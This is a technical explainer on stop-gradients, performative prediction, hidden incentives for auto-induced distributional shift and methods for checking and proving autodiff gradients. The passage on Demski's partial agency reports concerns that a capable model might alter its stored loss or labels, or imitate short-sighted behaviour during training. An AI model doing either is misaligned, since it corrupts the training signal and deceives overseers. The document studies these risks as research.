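If training treats the outcome as a constant, it holds q fixed and uses the derivative 2(p − q) = p − 0.4. Training then settles at p = 0.4, where q is also 0.4.

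| | Forecast | Probability of a run | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising through the effect | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Treating the outcome as constant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The accurate forecast gets the worse score because it makes the event less predictable. It also makes a run twice as likely. When the gradient is stopped, the forecast still influences the bank, but the update doesn't take that influence into account.

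Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they predict. Researchers call p = 0 performatively optimal and p = 0.4 performatively stable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) treats the two as separate targets. A stable forecast equals the probability it brings about, so it is a fixed point, as in the self-trained models discussed earlier.

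### Accurate forecasts and good scores

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast has a better expected score than any other, provided that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this condition to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

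Without the proviso, no strictly proper rule guarantees honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every such rule and every number strictly between 0 and 1, there is a form of influence that has that number as its only fixed point but makes some other forecast score better. If the influence is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome probability 0.

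For the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap between the best forecast and the true probability is at most half the slope of q. In the bank example, this bound is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.2. Specially designed scoring rules can make the gap arbitrarily small, but they must penalise the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

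A forecast at a fixed point can still score badly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of accuracy on the outcomes it brings about and still have the highest possible loss. For example, suppose a forecast of p causes an event to happen with probability q = 0.1 + 0.8p. The expected Brier score is then 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p², which is 0.1 at p = 0 and p = 1 but 0.25 at p = 0.5. The only fixed point is 0.5, so training that treats the outcome as constant converges to the forecast with the worst expected score.

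Ignoring the effect is therefore a mistake for anyone who wants low loss after deployment. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) warns that doing so can push a model in a direction that looks good on current data but does harm once the model is in use. The paper's method estimates how the data will shift and adds that estimate to the gradient.

There can also be several fixed points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank example, q equals p at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With small steps, stopped-gradient training ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above. The starting forecast therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive, and the update does not favor either outcome.

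### Which training schemes reach the fixed point

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, worked out which ways of training a forecaster lead to fixed points. What matters is which outcomes the scheme uses to judge a forecast. In the example with q = 0.2 + 0.5p, the schemes end up as follows:

| Training scheme | How it judges a forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
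| Repeated retraining | On outcomes that the previous forecast produced | 0.4 |
| Gradient descent on each observed score | With the observed outcome held fixed | 0.4 |
| No-regret learning | Against alternatives scored on the same outcomes | 0.4 |
| Market of many small traders | On outcomes that each trader barely affects | Near 0.4 |
| Policy gradient | On outcomes that the forecast itself produced | 0 |
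| Q-learning over forecasts | By the average score after each possible forecast | 0 |
| Search over training settings | By the total score of each run | Towards 0 |

Repeated retraining from p = 0 gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, halving the distance to 0.4 each time. It converges here because the slope of q is below 1. In general, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), retraining may fail to converge or reach a stable point that is poor or unfair.

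Gradient descent on observed scores needs no explicit stop-gradient because the program receives the outcome y as a plain number. Autodiff therefore returns 2(p − y), which averages to 2(p − q).

In no-regret learning, the forecaster's average score must approach that of the best alternative forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson proved that, if the scores are suitably bounded and continuous, the forecaster meets this condition exactly when its average prediction error goes to zero. They scored the alternatives on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own predictions. Other researchers have scored each alternative on the outcomes it would have produced, which leads to the performative optimum.

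Reward-based training reaches p = 0 without using any derivative of the outcome or knowing the formula for q. Suppose the current forecast is 0.4 and the program randomly publishes either 0.3 or 0.5. Their average scores are 0.23 and 0.25, and lower is better, so training makes 0.3 more likely. If the program instead scored both forecasts on outcomes that had followed a forecast of 0.4, each would average 0.25, and 0.4 itself would average 0.24.

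Reward-based training can also have an effect similar to a stop-gradient. Decoupled approval does this by sampling the action the program takes separately from the action it submits for rating. The action taken can still affect the rating, but the update does not reinforce it for doing so.

Treutlein and Hudson consider forecasters that reach fixed points safer than those that optimise their effect, because the former make accurate reports and do not choose among fixed points to serve a goal. They argue that the safest forecaster would make predictions only about things it cannot influence.

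### Shared parameters

The expression x·sg(x) is the simplest example of influence through shared parameters. No gradient flows through the second factor, but gradient descent still drives it to 0 because both factors are the same parameter. Such side effects do not always help training. In the two-state example of temporal-difference learning, each update also moved the frozen target further from the estimate.

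Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, are unusually exact about what their stop-gradient blocks. Their model answers questions about images, and before each answer it produces a series of internal vectors called latent tokens. An extra loss trains these tokens to represent the relevant part of the image. For one example, the loss is the sum of

sg(w)·h

over the tokens, where h measures how far a token falls short. The weight w is larger if the correct answer draws more attention to the token than wrong answers do.

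Without the stop-gradient, the product rule would give w∇h + h∇w for each token. The second term would mean the model could lower the loss by shifting attention so that its worst tokens count for less. Xiao and colleagues point out that detaching w removes only this term. The weights still change from one update to the next through the reward-based GRPO loss, any KL penalty (which they set to zero in their main training runs) and shared parameters. Because the GRPO loss rewards correct answers, it can favour a change in attention that the stop-gradient blocks in the extra loss.

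Removing the stop-gradient lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 63.7% to 62.6%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the shortcut. That is plausible, but accuracy alone does not show whether the weights on difficult tokens fell.

### Later data shaped by earlier outputs

A model's outputs can also end up in its later training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites findings that repeated training on generated text can narrow the range of text a model produces. This can happen even if no single update optimizes for it.

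*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) argues that ordinary supervised learning mostly does not favour outputs that make later data easier. Suppose a model could make the next question much easier by answering the current one slightly worse. The first update would penalise the worse answer. The second would strengthen whatever produced the good answer to the easier question, which is generally not what produced the worse answer. The manipulation could survive if the same parameters happened to produce both answers, but supervised learning does not systematically reward it. Reinforcement learning can reward it when it credits earlier actions with later rewards.

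### Selection among runs

An outer loop, such as a search over training settings, can restore the incentive to influence the outcome even if every update inside it treats the outcome as constant. Suppose the bank forecaster adds a weight penalty ½λp² to its loss. The stopped gradient becomes p − 0.4 + λp, so training ends at p = 0.4/(1 + λ). For λ = 0, 1 and 3, the forecasts are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the expected Brier scores are 0.24, 0.22 and 0.21. A search that keeps the training run with the lowest Brier score will therefore select larger and larger penalties, which move the forecast towards 0.

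Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner still would not learn that behaviour more often than chance. Changing the learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even when the loss stays the same.

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean 0, so the intended predictions are both 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current step's expected squared error, but removes the next step's error from the first number's randomness.

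Their reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. An agent earns 0 per step if it always cooperates and −½ if it always defects. The agent is trained only on the current reward, so it is supposed to defect.

Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners often failed when the population was large.

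They failed even when the program compared learners after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot fully explain the failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago and is receiving the benefit. This can happen without an outer loop. Q-learning that counted only the current reward still learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. A streak of cooperation earns −1 once and then 0 repeatedly, while a streak of defection earns ½ once and then −½ repeatedly, so long streaks make cooperation look better than it is for the current step. These Q-learning failures required a special starting state and an artificial first memory. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

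A third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, showing users an article raises their interest in similar ones, and users who like what they see return more often. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with and without selection for accuracy every 10 steps, and repeated this 20 times. Selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. At the same accuracy, selection produced more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Because the effects of recommendations on users were built into the simulation, the experiment shows that selection can amplify them but not how large they are on real sites.

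Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of a sacrifice goes to another learner. This reduced failures in the first two tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, though with 10 learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not help in the news simulation, where the copies drift apart and need different recommendations.

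### What stopping the path guarantees

In a single supervised update on fixed data, stopping the gradient along a path removes the incentive to exploit that path. The update depends on the current value of the stopped quantity but not on how that quantity would change with the parameters. In the bank example, every formula that gives q = 0.2 at p = 0 has a stopped gradient of −0.4 there, whether a higher forecast would alarm depositors or calm them.

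When the data are fixed, a model also cannot have influence through later examples, because its outputs cannot change them. Krueger and colleagues therefore hold that in supervised learning on independent examples from an unchanging source, the incentive to shift the data is absent, not merely hidden.

### Whether restricted optimisation is stable

Demski uses "partial agency" for optimisation through some channels of influence but not others. He finds it puzzling that this should last, because a training process that ignores a channel has no way to penalise a model for using it. One might therefore expect training to eventually favour a model that exploits every channel.

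His tentative answer is that learning favours partial agency by default. Learning requires repeated attempts with feedback on each, and it tends to credit the feedback to the attempt just before it. A strategy that manipulates the data to make them easier then has to compete with free riders, which benefit from the easier data without doing the manipulation.

He extends the argument to Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weights hypotheses by how well they have predicted the data so far. Suppose one hypothesis gives up 0.1 of log-probability per round to make later data easier to predict, and a second otherwise predicts equally well but gives up nothing. After 50 rounds, the first hypothesis's weight relative to the second has fallen to e⁻⁵ of its starting value, which is less than 1%. Eventually the first hypothesis has too little weight to affect the data.

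The argument depends on all competitors facing the same data. In Krueger and colleagues' population experiments, each learner had its own copy of the environment and kept the benefit of its sacrifices, so free riders had less of an advantage. Context swapping removes that private benefit, which fits its success in the two simple tests.

Free riders also don't prevent a forecast from influencing its own outcome. A bank forecaster that cares only about its current score, and takes its forecast's effect into account, will still choose p = 0. Ignoring future rewards is therefore a weaker restriction than putting a stop-gradient in front of the outcome. In the comments on Demski's post, Wei Dai made the related objection that supervised training might produce a model whose goal is to lower the number stored as its loss, and that a capable enough model could do this by altering the stored number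 or the label. Evan Hubinger thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a detailed model of the computer and training tends to find simpler models. But he also suggested that fully agentic models may be simpler than partially agentic ones, and that they can imitate short-sighted behaviour during training.

Rohin Shah attributed partial agency to the assumption, common in learning algorithms, that training examples are independent. He doubted that partial agency would survive in a model that could reason about its situation and was trying to maximise something over the whole course of events. Demski replied that the independence assumption is not essential, since Solomonoff induction does not make it. He claimed only that training can reward partial agency as long as "the rules of the game remain intact", so his argument does not cover a model clever enough to change those rules.

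## Checking what a training program differentiates

A stop-gradient (sg) removes an influence only if the program blocks the path its author meant to block. A misplaced stop-gradient leaves the printed loss unchanged, so a programmer has to test the gradient itself. The standard test gives wrong results on programs with stop-gradients, but a small change to the test fixes this.

### Why the usual test fails

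The usual test compares the autodiff gradient with a finite difference. To compute the finite difference, the test runs the program slightly above and slightly below the current input and divides the change in output by the distance between the two inputs. *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (Yang et al., 2023) lists built-in functions for this test in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX.

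For x·sg(x) at x = 3, a finite-difference test with a step of 0.01 gives (3.01² − 2.99²)/0.02 = 6, because sg acts as the identity in both runs. Autodiff correctly returns 3, so the test reports an error. Deleting the stop-gradient would make the test pass. In general, a program with a stop-gradient passes only where the stop-gradient has no effect on the gradient, as in softmax.

Another common check, the dot-product test, compares forward mode with reverse mode. If J is the matrix of derivatives, forward mode computes Ju for an input direction u, and reverse mode computes Jᵀv for an output direction v. The test checks that v·Ju equals u·Jᵀv. For x·sg(x) at x = 3, both modes return 3 and the test passes, but it would also pass if someone had forgotten the stop-gradient and both modes returned 6. Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Automatic Differentiation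 Pitfalls* that the two modes can agree on a wrong derivative.

### Moving only one copy

The two-copy definition of stop-gradient leads directly to a better test. For x·sg(x), the two-copy function is O(a, b) = ab. Holding b at 3 and moving only a gives

(3.01·3 − 2.99·3)/0.02 = 3,

which matches autodiff. For a model with many parameters θ, the test has three steps:

1. Write the loss as O(θ, θ′), using θ′ wherever the intended update treats the parameters as constant.
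2. Pick a random direction h and a small ε, and compute (O(θ + εh, θ) − O(θ − εh, θ))/2ε.
3. Compare the result with the dot product of h and the autodiff gradient.

This check takes two forward runs and one backward pass, regardless of the number of parameters. It misses any gradient error perpendicular to h, so it is worth trying several directions.

In the earlier temporal-difference example, raising the first parameter by 0.01 raises the old estimate by 0.01 and the target by 0.02. The finite difference is −1.2 if both move and 1.2 if the target stays fixed. The second value is the first entry of the update the method prescribes.

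The programmer has to derive the function O from the intended formula, not from the detach calls in the code. If the programmer copies a misplaced detach into O, the two sides will agree and the test will show only that the library implements detach correctly.

The same test works for other operators written with stop-gradient. Straight-through rounding becomes O(a, b) = a − b + round(b), whose slope in a is 1, and gradient reversal becomes O(a, b) = 2b − a, whose slope in a is −1. Clipping inside the backward pass needs a separate test of its backward map.

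Both runs need the same data and the same random numbers. If the program treats a sample as fixed, the test must reuse the sample itself, because the same random seed can produce a different sample when the parameters change. The test can either hold the outcome of every "if" fixed, which reproduces what autodiff does, or let the branches respond to θ, which can reveal mistakes such as a derivative of 0 at x = 0 for "if x = 0 then 0 else x".

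The step size also matters, because very small steps magnify rounding errors and large ones miss the curvature of the function. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a PyTorch program converts 16 to 16-bit precision. Adding 0.0001 to the input does not change the output, so the finite difference is 0 although the derivative is 1. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude cases where the input and output have different precisions. Hückelheim and colleagues recommend trying several step sizes. With the symmetric formula used here, the error from curvature should fall by a factor of four each time the step is halved, until rounding error dominates. In their demonstration, checking for this pattern revealed a relative error of only 10⁻⁸ in a gradient.

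### Running the symmetry test

A gradient that passes the two-copy test is the one the programmer wanted, but it may still be the gradient of no function. The symmetry test checks whether the Jacobian J of the update equals its transpose. For a million parameters J has a trillion entries, but there is no need to compute them all. If J is symmetric, then v·Ju = u·Jv for any two directions u and v, and

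Ju ≈ (F(w + εu) − F(w − εu))/2ε,

where F(w) is the gradient that the software returns at w. One comparison therefore takes four gradient evaluations.

This test must shift both copies of the parameters, and the program must recompute every detached quantity at the shifted values, because the test checks how the actual update changes during training. In the circling example, F(a, b) = (b, −a). With u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), v·Ju = −1 and u·Jv = 1. These values differ, so the update has no potential.

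If the entries of u and v are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the average of (v·Ju − u·Jv)² is the sum of the squared entries of J − Jᵀ. Averaging over a modest number of random pairs therefore estimates the total asymmetry, which one can compare with the average of (v·Ju)². If v·Ju and u·Jv differ by much more than the numerical error, no potential exists near that point. Agreement is weaker evidence, since J could be asymmetric at other points.

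The test should use the raw gradient, because an optimiser that gives parameters different learning rates can make even a true gradient look asymmetric. All four evaluations should use the same data. If the program samples from the model, the update for a single sample can be asymmetric even though the average update is a true gradient, as with some noisy spiking neurons. The test should then average the updates over many samples before comparing them, and draw those samples from the shifted model at each evaluation.

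The test calculates Ju with finite differences because applying autodiff to the update can give the wrong answer. For x·sg(x), nested autodiff gives a slope of 0, but the update's real slope is 1. In the circling example, it returns a Jacobian full of zeros, which is symmetric, so the update would pass the test even though it spirals outwards.

In any library where stop-gradient blocks differentiation at every level, as in JAX, nested autodiff returns the second derivatives of O in its first argument. These are always symmetric for smooth programs, so the autodiff version of the test cannot detect a missing potential unless the programmer writes the two copies explicitly and differentiates through both.

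If nested autodiff returns an asymmetric matrix for a smooth program, the cause is probably a bug in the library. Yang and colleagues found one in JAX's function for aᵇ. At a = 2 and b = 0, JAX returned 2 and 0.5 for the two mixed second derivatives, which should both be 0.5. JAX's developers marked the bug as urgent and fixed it immediately.

### Detach, no_grad and in-place edits

PyTorch has several ways to keep a value out of the gradient, and they are not interchangeable. The method detach returns a cut-off version of one value. A no_grad block instead tells PyTorch not to record the operations that run inside it. The following programs all compute x·c at x = 3:

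| How the program obtains c | Value | Reverse mode | Forward mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detaches x | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Computes 1·x inside no_grad | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Assigns x to c inside no_grad | 9 | 6 | 6 |

In the last row, no_grad has no effect because assigning a name is not an operation on numbers. The variable c is another name for x, and the multiplication happens outside the block. In the middle row, reverse mode has no record of how c was computed from x, but no_grad does not affect forward mode, which carries the derivative through. The dot-product test would catch this difference.

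Computing a network's output inside no_grad also blocks more than detaching it does. If a program computes the output normally and then detaches it for use in a target, the original output can still train the network through another part of the loss. Inside no_grad, the output can't train the network through either the target or the rest of the loss. This also saves memory, because PyTorch does not keep the intermediate values that a backward pass would need.

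An in-place edit, which overwrites the numbers in an existing tensor, does not generally stop the gradient. If a program doubles an intermediate result in place, PyTorch records the doubling and differentiates it. Overwriting the result with a constant does stop the gradient, because the new value no longer depends on the old one.

In-place edits are riskier when combined with `detach`, because a detached tensor shares its memory with the original. Suppose a program computes x·x at x = 3 and then, before the backward pass, writes 5 into the detached version of x. PyTorch detects that a value it saved for the backward pass has changed and raises an error. If the program makes the same edit through the older attribute `.data`, PyTorch does not detect the change. The loss is still 9, but the backward pass returns a gradient of 10 instead of 6.

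Shared memory can also invalidate the two-copy test. If the frozen copy is made with detach alone and the test shifts the parameters in place, both copies change and the result for x·sg(x) is 6 again. The frozen copy needs its own memory, which PyTorch's clone method provides.

### Pitfalls and library bugs

Hückelheim and colleagues describe four kinds of misleading derivative that occur even if the autodiff software has no bugs:

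- The function itself can have an unhelpful derivative. The average of cos(ωt) over a long time T approaches 0 for every positive ω, but its derivative with respect to ω keeps oscillating as T grows.
- The code can approximate a function in a way that loses its derivative. A sine function that looks up its values in a table is piecewise constant, so its derivative is 0 almost everywhere.
- A branch can have the right value and the wrong derivative. Some linear-algebra routines take a shortcut when a factor is exactly 0 or 1, and programs often use exactly these numbers.
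- Rounding can harm the derivative more than the value, as with log(eˣ − 1) near x = 0.

In the first case, autodiff is right and the finite difference is wrong. With a fixed step, the finite difference approaches 0 because it steps over the oscillations. A mismatch in any of these tests therefore needs explaining, but it doesn't show which result is wrong.

The third case can depend on the compiler. Replacing "if x = 0 then 0 else x" with "if x = 0 then sin x else x" gives the right derivative at 0, since cos 0 = 1. But a compiler may use the fact that x is 0 inside the branch to replace sin x with 0 before autodiff runs, which makes the derivative wrong again.

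Autodiff libraries also have ordinary bugs. Yang and colleagues built ∇Fuzz, a program that calls library functions with many automatically generated inputs. It compares each function's output with and without autodiff, then compares the derivatives from reverse mode, forward mode and finite differences. It found 173 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow, and developers had confirmed 144 of them when the paper appeared.

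The confirmed bugs included 107 in autodiff, of which 46 affected only reverse mode, 14 only forward mode, and 47 both. Another four were in the libraries' own finite-difference checkers. Some bugs changed the function's value as well as its derivative. For example, one JAX function returned 1 when called normally and 4 under reverse mode.

One of the PyTorch bugs comes from the familiar problem with branches. The function hardshrink returns 0 for inputs whose absolute value is at most a chosen threshold and leaves other inputs unchanged. With a threshold of 0 it is the identity function, but both forward and reverse mode gave it a derivative of 0 at x = 0, so only the finite difference exposed the error.

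These comparisons also produce false alarms. Without filtering, two thirds of the derivative mismatches that ∇Fuzz reported were not bugs. Discarding mismatches caused by kinks or by changes of numerical precision reduced the share to 22%. A working stop-gradient would also cause a false alarm, because ∇Fuzz checks the derivative against the function's values, and stop-gradient is meant to make the two disagree.

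Neither study measures how often programmers forget a detach or put one in the wrong place. ∇Fuzz tests library functions rather than users' training programs, and Hückelheim and colleagues give examples without frequencies. The known cases come mostly from work on particular methods, such as particle filters whose gradients omit the effect of resampling. *What Broke & Why* comes closest to giving a frequency, claiming that nearly every GRPO implementation uses a KL penalty with the wrong gradient.

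Such mistakes can go unexplained for a long time, because noisy data or a poor choice of model can produce the same symptoms. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) cites a model whose loss kept diverging halfway through training in Theano, an early machine-learning library. Its developers concluded that a bug was the most likely cause only after several experiments and comparisons with other software, and had not found it when the paper appeared.

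### Machine-checked proofs

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs it is run on, a proof covers every input that meets its conditions. Selsam and colleagues used Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof), to build Certigrad, a system for training stochastic computation graphs.

They illustrate the method with log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean reduces the task to showing that 1/(1 + eˣ) equals eˣ/(1 + eˣ). This equation is false, and its right-hand side is the correct derivative.

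Certigrad's main theorem states that the average of the sampled gradients is the gradient of the expected cost. It has four conditions:

- The graph is well formed, so each node has a unique name and each cost is a single number.
- The necessary derivatives exist, whatever the random choices turn out to be.
- The integrals in the theorem exist.
- One can exchange the derivatives with those integrals.

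Selsam and colleagues found two programming errors while proving a faster version of the algorithm equivalent to a simple one. They also wrote a program that proves the four conditions for particular models, and used it on a variational autoencoder. Training that model took only 7% longer per pass through the data than in TensorFlow.

The theorem is about exact real numbers, and its proof relies on basic facts of calculus that Selsam and colleagues assumed rather than proved. A single false assumption could make the proof worthless. For example, assuming x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0 lets one prove that 0 = 1.

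PyTorch builds its record while the program runs, a style called define-by-run. De Vilhena and Pottier (2023), in *Verifying an Effect-Handler-Based Define-by-Run Reverse-Mode AD Library*, used the proof assistant Coq to prove a small library of this kind correct. They showed that if the library receives a program for an expression E, it returns a program for the derivative E′. Because the result is a program of the same kind, the theorem also covers higher derivatives. They translated the original OCaml code by hand into the language used for the proof, and the translation itself is unverified.

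The library handles expressions in one variable built from 0, 1, addition and multiplication. These are all polynomials, so stop-gradient cannot be one of them.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that covers most of the operations in modern networks. It uses Lean to prove that reverse mode is correct for any graph whose operations each have a correct derivative rule. The theorem covers first derivatives in exact arithmetic. TorchLean can run detach, but according to the paper, its derivative proofs do not cover detach, random number generation or the code for graphics processors.

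The proof has two stages. The first shows that forward and reverse mode satisfy v·Ju = u·Jᵀv, the equation that the dot-product test checks. Stop-gradient would pass this stage because its derivative rules return 0 in both modes, so both sides are 0. The second stage requires an operation's forward and reverse rules to match the derivative of the function it computes. Stop-gradient would fail this stage because it computes the identity function, whose derivative is 1.

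TorchLean also defines losses for self-supervised learning that use a detached target. It treats the target as an ordinary value and proves that the loss depends only on the parts of the target that the loss selects. This proof does not cover the gradient, but the main theorem applies if θ′ is a separate input to the graph, because O(θ, θ′) contains no stop-gradient. The missing step is a proof that a program with detach returns the same gradient as this two-input version.

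Certigrad, TorchLean, and de Vilhena and Pottier's library all lack a theorem about the gradient of a program with stop-gradient. The induction on two-copy functions suggests that such a theorem would not be especially hard to prove, at least for first derivatives of programs without sampling.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it. *Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference* (Lee, Rival and Yang, 2022) uses it to choose a gradient estimator for each random variable. The analysis looks for the differentiable parts of a program. It uses reparameterisation there, because this usually has less noise, and the score-function estimator elsewhere. This keeps reparameterisation from wrongly giving a gradient of 0 for a comparison such as x ≤ 3.

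They tested the analysis on 13 programs in Pyro, a language for probabilistic models built on PyTorch. Pyro already used reparameterisation selectively in these programs, but without a proof that this was safe. The analysis reproduced Pyro's choices and proved that they met the differentiability requirement. Proving that the gradient estimate is unbiased also requires a separate check of a regularity condition.

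Such analyses can be wrong. Lee, Rival and Yang found errors in two published analyses of continuity. One analysis relied on the assumption that if two functions are continuous in each variable separately, so is their composition. This is false because a function can be continuous in each of two variables and still jump when both change together.

### From a correct gradient to a training step

A correct gradient is only one part of a training step. Selsam and colleagues trained their model with Adam, but Certigrad's theorem covers only the gradient that Adam receives. TorchLean includes several optimisers but no proofs of what they optimise.

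Programs also commonly clip the gradient before the optimiser uses it, which can change the direction of the average update even when every gradient is correct. If three batches have gradients of 4, −1 and −1, their average is ⅔. Limiting each to a size of 1 gives 1, −1 and −1, and the average becomes −⅓, which has the opposite sign.

Mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers for part of the calculation to save time and memory, can leave a weight unchanged by an update. If a weight of 1 is stored in the common 16-bit format, subtracting 0.0001 leaves it at 1, because the next smaller number the format can represent is about 0.9995. Programs often keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for this reason.

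The numerical tests can include these effects if F(w) is the complete change one training step makes to the parameters, always starting from the same optimiser state. The result is harder to interpret, because harmless differences in learning rates may then cause an asymmetry.

Data collection is harder to include. The proofs take the training data, or the distribution that produces it, as given. If the model's outputs affect later data, a test of the whole process has to collect new data at each shifted parameter value. This is feasible in a simulator but rarely with a model that people are already using.
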